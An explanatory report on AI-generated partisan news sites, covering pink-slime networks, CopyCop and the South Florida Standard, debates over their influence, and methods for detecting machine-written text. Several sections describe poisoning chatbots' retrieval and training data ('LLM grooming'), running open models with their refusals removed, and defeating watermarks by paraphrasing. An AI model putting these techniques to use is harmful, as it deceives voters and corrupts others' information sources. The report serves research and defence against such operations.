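# AI-generated partisan news sites and their effect on the information ecosystem

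## What an AI-generated partisan news site is and how one is made

An AI-generated partisan news site is a website that looks like a news outlet, carries articles written by a language model (the kind of software that powers ChatGPT), and exists to help a political party, a candidate, an interest group or a state. The person, firm or group that runs the site usually hides its name and purpose. Some operators run a single site with a town or region in its name, while others run several hundred. The sites combine two older practices, publishing political material in the guise of a local newspaper and mass-producing cheap web text to sell advertising.

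### Definitions and what they leave out

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, keeps a list of what it calls AI content farms, which had just over 3,000 entries in March 2026. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, sets four conditions that a site must meet to be listed. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content, and strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in many of the articles. The site's layout or name must let an average reader assume that human journalists wrote it. The site must also not clearly disclose its use of AI.

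The oversight condition keeps ordinary newsrooms off the list, even if they use AI heavily, as long as human editors check the results. Many newsrooms use AI this way. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers used Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, to check 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. When the researchers looked for disclosure, only 4% of articles disclosed AI use. A lack of disclosure therefore does little to distinguish a content farm from a regular paper. The main difference is human oversight, which outsiders can rarely observe directly.

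None of the four conditions in NewsGuard's definition concerns politics. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) examined the Courier, a site that did not disclose who was behind it and whose stories largely matched a conservative view of the news. One anonymous article cited "confidential sources" against a "left-wing educator" running for a post in an Orange County school district. If people write the Courier's articles, the site does not meet NewsGuard's definition, however partisan it is.

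AI-generated news sites vary in how much of their text a machine writes and in whether their operators want revenue or influence, so these two scales describe them better than a single label. Brown Brothers Media's sites are machine-written and run for revenue. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company's owners bought legitimate news sites, filled them with AI text under the names of fake writers, and claimed 50 million page views a month. Prism News is similar, using AI to rewrite local reporting in northern Michigan (Howard, 2026, *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting*). It runs on venture capital, advertises its use of AI and generally avoids partisan content, according to *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*. The Wire by Acutus, covered in Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated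 News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), is also machine-written but seeks influence more than revenue.

Most of the sites on NewsGuard's list are probably not partisan. This is an inference from NewsGuard's description of the sites, since it publishes no breakdown by aim. The sites typically have bland names, such as Times Business News, and many are funded by programmatic advertising, which is sold automatically, often without brands knowing which sites carry their ads. The list's total is therefore a poor guide to how many AI-written sites have a political purpose.

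### Pink slime before generative AI

Partisan operators were imitating local newspapers well before a language model could write a passable article. The practice is called "pink slime", after a processed meat filler. In 2012 a whistleblower applied the term to Journatic, a company that supplied newspapers with cheap, partly automated local stories. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Pink Slime* recounts that Journatic put fake bylines on stories about Chicago's southern suburbs written by freelancers in the Philippines. The Tow Center, a research institute at Columbia University, uses the term for content that mimics local news but is not open about its intent, authorship, ownership or funding, and whose main original contribution is partisan material or "reputation laundering". It excludes clickbait ad farms because they exist to make money.

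Journatic's successor, Metric Media, became the largest such network. In *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, Cordeiro counts about 450 sites in 2019 and more than 1,200 by mid-2020. The Tow Center counts more than 1,100 and documents ties to conservative donors and advocacy groups. Software wrote most of the stories from public data such as census figures and petrol prices. Cordeiro collected about 7,500 article entries from over 1,000 of the sites, covering July 2019 to January 2024, and a word-scoring program rated 62% of them neutral in tone. This is weak evidence about slant, because a site can also push an agenda through its choice of subjects, and the recurring ones included crime, schools and population change. The political message was plainest in the content with a human byline, which made up only about a tenth of the total. The network's Facebook posts surged before the 2020 and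 2022 elections.

Democrats built networks too. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, all under the company Local Report Inc. Six writers from the American Independent, an outlet founded by a Democratic operative, supplied stories to most or all of them. Each site mixed local sports and attractions with attacks on Republican candidates. The American Independent's executive editor spoke of a "co-publishing agreement" and said her organisation was bringing fact-based news to places where local papers had closed. *Just in time for the midterms* (Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2022) described five more sites in the same style, which also printed paper editions and bought Facebook ads to widen their audience.

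Local Report barely promoted its own stories. Their value was that campaigns could cite them, as the Democratic parties of Georgia and Michigan did. Campaign mailers used the Main Street Sentinel, a quasi-local site that soon vanished, in the same way. The Columbia Journalism Review's *One super PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site* counted 69 citations of it in 92 mailers about Michigan races from a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures.

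Much of what these networks published was true, or at least ordinary. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) tested pink slime articles on three programs trained to recognise fake news. All three labelled only 7% of the articles fake, and 60% passed all three. The networks mainly deceive readers about who is behind the articles and why, which fact-checking a single article will not reveal.

### What language models changed

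In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, NewsGuard's analysts found 49 news sites in seven languages that AI appeared to write mostly or entirely, according to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*. The most obvious change was that such sites had become cheaper to make. In the Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), Jack Brewster, a NewsGuard journalist, described launching an automated partisan local news site in two days with no expertise. He said it could publish thousands of articles a day, although The Star's *The quick, cheap, easy process of building an AI-generated disinformation website* (2024) gave the figure as dozens. A reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer and other suppliers a total of $365.63 for a similar automated site. It published 53 articles on one Monday in June 2024, including an uncredited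 copy of a story he had published that day. At that pace, the set-up cost falls to about a dollar an article within a week, excluding running costs.

*Generative propaganda* studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia as it adopted AI. The site then produced more articles on a wider range of topics, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. A language model can write both a report on petrol prices and an argument against a governor. Metric Media's older automation could write only the first, because it inserted numbers into fixed sentences.

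A language model can also translate text and invent a staff for the site. The clearest evidence comes from a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) described twelve sites that posed as American, British and French outlets. Its *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reported that the operators had set up more than 300 sites that year and had added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future judges it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, runs the network with support from Russian military intelligence.

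People created the CopyCop stories that spread furthest. These included forged documents, staged whistleblower interviews, and a false report that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles. One social media post of that story drew over 250,000 views in a day. The thousands of AI-written articles around such pieces mostly make the site look active, so AI helped CopyCop more by making its sites convincing than by writing persuasive prose. Metric Media had divided the work in much the same way, with automated filler around a core of political articles written by people.

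### How operators build a site

An operator starts by buying domain names, which cost about $10 each. Recorded Future found that CopyCop registered 120 sites between 10 and 12 May 2024. The names, such as the Miami Chronicle and the Boston Times, sound like regional papers, and some early ones imitated American newspapers that had closed. An operator with more money can buy a real title, as Brown Brothers Media did.

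The operator then chooses a template. WordPress, a common web publishing program, offers ready-made news designs with a masthead, section menus and article pages. In 2025, several CopyCop sites still had the title "The World Times", the placeholder in one such design.

The site then needs text. An operator can prompt a model for articles, but a model on its own has no information about the day's news. The documented networks mostly copy articles from working newsrooms using a scraper, a program that collects web pages automatically. CopyCop took articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian media. Recorded Future traced some of the copying because image files on the English-language sites had Cyrillic names that matched headlines in the Russian outlet Gazeta.

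The language model adds the slant when it rewrites the copied article. More than 90 articles on one CopyCop site still contained the operator's instruction to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". According to a note left in another article, Republicans, Donald Trump and Russia were to be portrayed positively, and Democrats, Joe Biden and big corporations negatively. The early articles showed signs of OpenAI's models. By 2025 the operators were probably running altered versions of Meta's free Llama 3 model on their own servers. These versions lack the original's built-in refusals, but Recorded Future suspects that they also follow instructions less reliably. Some published articles include the model's requests for clarification.

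Bylines and portraits help make the sites look as if journalists write them. The 120 sites of May 2024 had over 1,000 author profiles. Other sites use the names of real people. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, reported that the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn had found at least three journalists whose author pages at centraljersey.com included stories they did not write.

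After that, the site can publish automatically on a schedule. CopyCop's sites uploaded articles every 60 minutes, and by March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000. Many sites publish only rewritten news for months. Of 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered on a single day in January 2025, 29 were still republishing rewritten news that September and had neither carried an original CopyCop story nor been mentioned on social media.

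Automation helps least with getting the articles to readers. The main routes are search engines, social media, chatbots that look up web pages before they answer, and feeds such as Google Discover, which shows phone users a personalised stream of articles without a search. CopyCop relies on friendly influencers and other Russian networks to spread its stories. Its new AI-written articles had drawn little or no amplification on social media by early June 2024. Chatbots are a newer route. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's responses were picking up sites of unknown origin that targeted key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

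### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard is a small example of how such a site is made. In the spring of 2026 it was publishing three stories a day, including weekends. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026), an investigation for The Florida Trib, found that the articles were rewritten copies of other outlets' work and that AI had created the staff, including their headshots and biographies. The fictitious editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, was described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah.

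The full report, which Miami public radio station WLRN also carried, explains how the Trib and the podcast Question Everything found the owner. Much of the copied material seemed to come from Florida Politics, a site that political insiders read closely. Casey Frechette, who teaches journalism at the University of South Florida, matched the Standard's source code to that of two other sites, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download. He was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients push unwanted results down in Google searches. Its founder, Drew Chapin, acknowledged that the Standard was his.

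Chapin described the Standard as an experiment in building authority with search engines. At least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites shared names with people whom prosecutors had accused or courts had convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators called the matches coincidental and said AI had generated the names at random. Chapin, who pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021, would neither confirm nor deny that any of these people were clients. One possible explanation, given his trade, is that every new page under a person's name competes with the old court report in search results.

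He told the reporters that he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors in total, or roughly a dozen visitors a page. To show how little work it took, he had an AI assistant build a new site in front of a reporter. In 15 minutes, it had a mission statement, masthead, staff and articles. He said the experiment had largely failed because search engines could tell his sites from real newspapers. He took the Standard offline after the Trib began asking questions. *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026) noted that by September the Standard's address led visitors to the Trib's investigation.

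The Standard fits NewsGuard's description of an AI content farm and comes close to what the Tow Center means by reputation laundering. It was not a partisan site, because no party, candidate or cause seems to have backed it. But Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist who studies pink slime, saw "obvious political uses" for such sites. He said they are already in place to run paid articles when a campaign needs good publicity or a company wants to sway opinion.

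## Three views of how much these sites matter

The South Florida Standard cost almost nothing to run, and very few people read it. Researchers and journalists disagree about which fact matters more. Some fear that the low cost lets operators flood the web. Others respond that text nobody reads has little effect, however much of it there is. More recently, some have argued that the small readership doesn't matter, because some operators now publish for search engines and chatbots.

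### The supply view

In March 2026 NewsGuard described AI content farms as accelerating "pollution", with hundreds of new sites appearing each month. It attributes the growth to programmatic advertising, which it says provides "an economic incentive for their creation at scale" unless brands exclude the sites. Because text costs almost nothing to produce, a site can cover its costs with few visitors, and an operator who loses one site can open another.

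Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has catalogued thousands of these sites, argues that they take advertising money from real publishers (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). Most of the operators specialise in search engine optimisation, which means making pages rank higher in search results. They copy or invent articles and try to place them in Google Discover, where a success can bring in thousands of dollars a day in advertising. Newspapers compete for the same slots, and the British publisher Reach said in late 2024 that Discover had become its largest source of visitors.

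Manach also thinks that sites run purely for profit can publish political falsehoods, because frightening headlines attract clicks. Discover recommended invented stories that the French government would take money from savings accounts to finance the war in Ukraine, and that banknotes would disappear in France. Journalists at other outlets repeated a false report about annual inspections for older cars. Manach called the sites a threat to journalism and "also our democracies".

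Researchers on local news worry more that these sites pass as real local newspapers. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist, wrote that people can be "tricked into thinking they were real and trustworthy", according to AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*. The Tow Center warned that partisan local sites risk "undermining faith in legitimate local journalism", in a passage reprinted in Editor & Publisher's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status*. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs* noted that politically backed outlets have found more space as local papers lose revenue, reporters and readers. Kennedy (2026), in *In the midst of a national freakout over AI, here's the latest*, wrote that outlets relying on AI are "hollowing out" the news business. If these claims are right, the imitations weaken newspapers and so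 make room for more imitations.

This argument's claim about lost revenue holds even if readers click on stories without believing them. But it assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to newsrooms. That is plausible in Discover, where one story displaces another, and less certain for programmatic advertising, since a brand might have spent the same budget on social media. The claim also fits commercial content farms much better than partisan sites, whose sponsors can cover their costs. The misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told AARP that pink slime sites typically have no paywalls or pop-up ads.

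The claims about deception and trust are in tension. A reader who mistakes an imitation for a newspaper is misled but has no new reason to distrust newspapers. Recognising the imitation may make readers trust all local news less, or could send them back to a newspaper they know, but in either case that site has not fooled them. Both harms can occur in the same town, to different people or at different times, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

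The rest of the argument depends on whether volume leads to exposure. Google told Waugh that its systems keep "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Even if that is true, an operator who can make thousands of cheap attempts needs only a few to succeed. The supply view can therefore hold even if nobody wants these sites, as long as the filters at Google and other platforms let through a roughly steady share of the content as its volume grows.

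### The sceptical view

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They reasoned that producing more misinformation would increase its spread only if people wanted more than they could find or if it was in short supply, and they found no support for either condition. Misinformation was already cheap to make, abundant and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group consumed most of it, and its members tended to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. These people already had plenty to choose from, and another false story offered them little because they cared more about the broad narrative than the particulars.

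Another argument for this view is that information has no effect unless people see it, and their attention is limited. If AI doesn't increase people's demand for misinformation or the time they have to read it, most of the extra text will go unread.

They apply similar reasoning to the fear that AI will make misinformation more convincing. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would not see the improved misinformation. Newsrooms can also use AI to improve their work. Earlier work by Altay and Mercier with Alberto Acerbi estimated that, because reliable news is so much more common, the boost to misinformation's appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times as large as the boost to reliable news to outweigh it. They also point out that the main obstacle to tailoring messages to individuals is the cost of reaching people, which a language model does not lower. CopyCop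 also had difficulty reaching people.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that alarm is itself harmful because it lowers trust in accurate news and the institutions that produce it. This is consistent with their view that persuasion is difficult, because warnings about AI appear in the mainstream outlets that most people read. One pair of experiments partly supports the claim, though the drop was in trust in AI text, not in newspapers. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a warning lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information without significantly reducing the influence of a misleading article.

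Two of the authors, Simon and Altay, later made the same case about voting in *Generative AI and elections*, where they wrote that people should worry more about humans than about AI systems. Plagiarism Today reached a similar conclusion about The Wire by Acutus, which hardly anyone visited. The article called the site a clumsy experiment and saw a greater danger in established publishers that put a trusted name on AI text. Simon and his co-authors had expected publishers' own controls to limit that problem, but conceded that a failure to adopt them would be a concern.

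This argument is about misinformation, which makes it harder to apply to partisan news sites. Most pink slime is true or ordinary, but it hides its sponsor. People may have all the conspiracy theories they want and still lack news about their school board. A town whose newspaper has closed may well have unmet demand for something that looks like local news, and by the argument's own logic, extra supply could then spread. Evidence about the appetite for falsehoods cannot show whether residents actually turn to the imitations.

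The argument also assumes that people mostly choose what they read, but someone who sees a story about confiscated savings while scrolling through Discover did not look for it. Because attention is finite, such a story cannot add to the total time spent reading, but it can take the place of a newspaper article. Exposure can also be low on average nationally but heavier in one district, which could matter in a close local race.

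Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. The sceptical case is therefore least certain in some of the places where foreign operators have been expanding, such as the Sahel.

### The machine-audience view

Some propaganda sites are so badly built that researchers doubt their operators want human readers. The main example is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of near-identical sites that copy articles from Russian media and Telegram channels and translate them automatically but, unlike CopyCop, don't rewrite them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that tracks disinformation, found in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the sites had no search function, overlapping images and scrolling that often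 failed. The sites had very few visitors, and the researchers saw no sign that the operators were trying to attract more. By contrast, the Russian state broadcaster RT runs sites with clear menus and working search.

The researchers concluded that the most likely intended audience was "not human users, but automated ones". They meant mainly crawlers, which collect web pages for search engines, chatbots and the training data of language models. They named the technique of publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb or repeat its claims "LLM grooming". The timing is consistent with their conclusion, since the network appeared in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT.

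Published text can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the live web after a user asks a question and answers from the pages it finds. In training, the model learns from the text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), explains why training worries researchers more. A company can block a bad site from retrieval at any time, but the lab argues that once a model has learned harmful text, the only remedy is to retrain the model, which is very expensive.

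American researchers who studied the 2026 midterm elections were concerned mainly with chatbots retrieving these sites. Two of them wrote in Politico Magazine that voters were unknowingly getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). A careful reader of the site itself might notice the missing address or the invented staff, but a summary removes those clues. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) pointed out that a chatbot can name the publication and still leave the voter unaware of who is behind it.

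Chatbots' choice of sources may favour such sites. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), chatbots rarely use articles behind a paywall and are more likely to cite local news than national news. A free site with a town's name in its title fits both patterns. Campaigns have started to adapt by expanding the policy pages and question-and-answer sections on their websites. Robinson, in *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, urged his political allies to publish searchable answers to their opponents' attacks, because a chatbot will otherwise rely on "the content that does exist". He was describing what researchers call a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist, so poor ones rank high.

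Bad design and low traffic are weak evidence that a site is meant for machines. Failed sites also have low traffic, as Drew Chapin's did, and a contractor paid per article would have no reason to fix the scrolling. The American Sunlight Project itself listed two other possible motives, both involving human readers, which it considered compatible with grooming. The network might aim to saturate the web so that people come across its claims somewhere, or to make the claims familiar by repeating them through several apparently separate sources. People tend to believe a statement more readily after meeting it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

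Motives are just as hard to read on smaller sites. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* is a blog post by a writer who had been fooled by the site's invented story about AI replacing staff at struggling newspapers. The writer suspected that The Editorial published China-friendly articles for language models to absorb, and stories about journalism to win links from trusted people, but conceded that "that might not be it at all". If heavy traffic is taken as proof of influence and no traffic as proof of a hidden machine audience, no traffic figure could count against the theory. Operators' instructions, contracts or payments would be better evidence of motive than page design.

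The harm depends less on intent, since a model could absorb text that nobody wrote for it. But the text must still survive filtering, and the American Sunlight Project acknowledged that outsiders do not know whether developers remove duplicates. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Pravda publishes the same article on dozens of sites. DFRLab noted that Meta removes duplicates and scores text for quality before training, and judged that success in getting propaganda into models varied greatly, "often by chance".

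For a site to influence a chatbot's answer through retrieval, the chatbot has to choose the site's page and repeat its claim without a warning. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots mostly rejected the false stories put to them. The article also reported a finding by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Volume alone is therefore a poor guide to influence. An operator is more likely to influence an answer about a House race that no newspaper covers, or about a newly invented claim that no one has rebutted.

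Finally, a person has to ask the question and believe the answer. Google's spokesman objected that the questions in NPR's test were "rare" in normal use, which is the sceptics' point about demand applied to chatbots. The machine-audience view still depends on human attention, but it means that far more people can encounter a site's claims than visit the site.

### Overlaps and interests

These views are largely compatible. Someone can believe that the sites are multiplying, that few people visit them and that chatbots still cite them. NewsGuard is close to that position. It warns about volume, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard's work on Pravda built on the American Sunlight Project's findings. Advocates of the machine-audience view rely on the sceptics' observation that audiences are small, which they treat as a clue to motive.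 The sceptics and those who fear that the sites are draining money from news organisations both want those organisations to be stronger.

The views conflict directly on whether greater volume misleads many more readers and whether publicising the threat does more good than harm. Revenue is a side issue in that dispute, because a newspaper can lose advertising to a site that changes nobody's mind.

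Several participants have a financial interest. NewsGuard sells source ratings and data to AI companies, and it published its warning about accelerating pollution as it launched a detection service. Demand for its products rises when people worry about content farms and chatbot answers. News publishers compete with the sites for advertising, and Google benefits if the public believes its filters work. These interests are a reason to check how each party counted and which questions it tested, though they don't make the figures wrong.

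### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can address.

- How many sites are there, and how many are partisan? The sceptics can accept rapid growth. The supply view would lose much of its political importance if nearly all the new sites existed only to sell advertising.
- What do the people who pay for them want? Some may want advertising income or votes, while others want material for campaigns to quote or text for machines to collect. Low traffic means failure for some of these aims and very little for others.
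- Who reads the sites, and do they change anyone's mind? This is the main dispute between the supply view and the sceptics. Towns without a newspaper are the hardest test for the sceptical case.
- Do chatbots repeat what the sites publish, and do they say who is behind it? A citation counts for more if voters commonly ask the question that produced it.
- Does the text enter training data and alter what later models say? The machine-audience view needs evidence of both, because a crawler can collect a page that no developer ever uses.

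## How AI-written news sites are detected

Any count of AI-written news sites depends on the method used to identify them. Investigators can examine the text to judge whether a machine wrote it. They can also examine domain registrations, advertising accounts and supposed staff to find out which sites are connected and who runs them.

### Leftover phrases and predictable words

The simplest method is to look for chatbot phrases or formatting left in the text by mistake. According to Harvard Chan School, NewsGuard's analysts found their first 49 sites in 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, using several search engines and a media monitoring platform. They then classified the text to confirm that AI had written most or all of each site. A leftover phrase is strong evidence, because a reporter has little reason to type one. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study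 of machine-written websites, describes a site where every car-maintenance guide opened with a formatting marker that chatbots put around computer code. But an operator can remove such phrases with a simple filter, so their absence is only weak evidence that people wrote a site.

Statistical tests look at the choice of words instead. A language model works by giving every possible next word a probability. A detector can run a finished article through a model and record the probability of each word that actually came next. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

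perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p(word | the words before it) )

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Human writing is usually less predictable, and its predictability varies more. According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, therefore measured both the level of perplexity and how much it varied across a text.

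DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a passage with altered copies of itself. A second model replaces some of the words to make many slightly different versions, and the detector calculates

d = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

A model-written passage tends to lie near a peak of that model's probability, so almost any change makes it less likely, and d, the average drop in log probability, is large. Changes to a human passage can make it more or less likely, so d is usually closer to zero. Researchers call this a test of probability curvature because it measures how sharply the probability falls around the passage. Binoculars, a later method, divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under another model. This partly corrects for subjects that make any writing about them look unusual.

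Perplexity methods are known to mislabel famous texts as AI-written, because a model can easily predict text that was in its training data. They can flag the Declaration of Independence, for example, and He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, mislabeled a site that hosts the Bible.

Newer models write less predictably, which is a greater problem. In 2025 He and Govindan generated sites with the AI tool of Wix, a website builder, and the typical page had a Binoculars score of 0.86, where lower means more machine-like. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the typical score was 0.97, within the human range, and the system recognised none of 67 new sites. Researchers still use these methods because they are cheap. He and Govindan estimated that checking 100,000 sites would cost about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram.

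### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between human and AI writing from labelled examples. Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram Labs, described how the company built its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents, none written after 2021. For each one they used in training, a language model wrote a "mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a student essay, the model suggested a title and then wrote an essay with that title. This pairing leaves style as the main difference between the human and AI texts, so the classifier is less likely to learn shortcuts, such as that AI texts are shorter or concern different subjects.

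Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per type of text, because most were too easy. The company therefore ran the partly trained classifier over its pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged as AI. It created a mirror for each, added both texts to the training set, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In the company's own tests, this reduced the false positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly labelled as AI) from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 0.55% to 0.001% for news.

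The software divides an article into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claim that a newer version, Pangram 4, catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags one human document in about 24,000.

General-purpose chatbots have recently caught up with specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) plainly instructed several models to judge who had written a document, using 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, though the result does little to favour the company. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with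 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. The chatbots can also quote the passages behind a verdict for a human reviewer to check.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. Emi and Spero describe a 2023 scheme in which the model uses a secret set of "green" words more often than chance would predict. If half of the vocabulary is green, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 140 is almost six standard deviations above that average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Anyone who knows the set can run this check without guessing about style.

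The software that picks each word adds the watermark, so someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Many capable models without watermarks are already in circulation, and nobody can recall them. CopyCop, which probably runs its own copy of an open model, would escape any such scheme. An operator who uses a watermarked commercial model can have a second model paraphrase the output, which disrupts the pattern. Emi and Spero called watermark-based detection "currently impractical" in 2024. They were selling an alternative, but open models are a problem for watermarking regardless.

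### What a single flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half of the articles it flags if AI-written articles are rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For 10,000 articles, the results are:

| Share that AI wrote | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
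| 1% | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49% |

If p is the share of articles that AI wrote, s the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the second row, catching every AI article would raise the share of correct flags only from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.02% would raise it to 98%. This is why Pangram and its competitors try so hard to avoid flagging human writing, even if that means missing some AI text.

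### Judging a whole site

A researcher can classify a site by testing many of its articles. Out of 100 articles, the same detector will flag about 95 if AI wrote them all and about one if people did. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more flags on the human-written site is about 1 in 13 million. A threshold of ten would still be too low in practice, because many ordinary newspapers publish some AI text. A researcher could require 50 flags and miss almost no fully AI-written site.

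However, errors on the same site are often not independent. Suppose one human-run site in 100 has a page template that makes the detector flag every article. The false positive rate per article is still 1%, but testing 100 articles from such a site gives no more information than testing one. If AI writes 1% of sites, about half the sites the researcher flags will again be human-run.

In most real cases, a detector's errors on articles from the same site are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics treats n articles as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between those errors. If r is just 0.1, 100 articles are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

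He and Govindan measured the actual gain using 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before language models were in common use, and 1,172 copies in which a model had replaced the main text. With one page per site, their system wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human sites and missed 15.2% of the AI ones. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first five pages, as one would expect if the remaining errors affect entire sites. The causes they found included the memorised Bible text and disclaimers at the foot of every page. To prevent such errors, the system discards pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site.

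Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They set an open version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, then ran it on web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular domains, which suggested to the researchers that templates were triggering the detector. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pre-2022 pages.

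Translation can also lead a detector to flag human writing as AI-written. A newsroom that publishes in two languages may put every story through translation software, so a detector could wrongly flag all of them. Pangram Labs acknowledged that version 3.3 of its detector wrongly flagged slightly more human text after Google Translate had processed it. The documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

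The texts a detector misses also cluster by operator, because an operator tends to use one model for everything. If the detector does not recognise that model's style, checking more of the operator's articles will not help. The system built by He and Govindan missed all 67 of the new Wix sites, even though it had 15 pages from each.

### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most detailed independent test that includes news. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles averaging 460 words, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of the human news articles, Originality.ai 0.26% and GPTZero 1%. Pangram missed at most 0.33% of the news articles written by any one model. RoBERTa, a free detector trained on text from an early model, wrongly flagged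 78% of the human news articles. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off to suit these texts, so the figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy.

They also found that if users limited the false positive rate to 0.5%, only Pangram would still catch nearly all of the AI text.

Other tests also found that the better detectors rarely flag human news. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of them, GPTZero 0.12% and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, 3%. The study then counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of these three detectors agreed. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 AI texts and 200 human texts, a quarter of which were news articles, and found no errors. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate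 could still be as high as about 1.5%.

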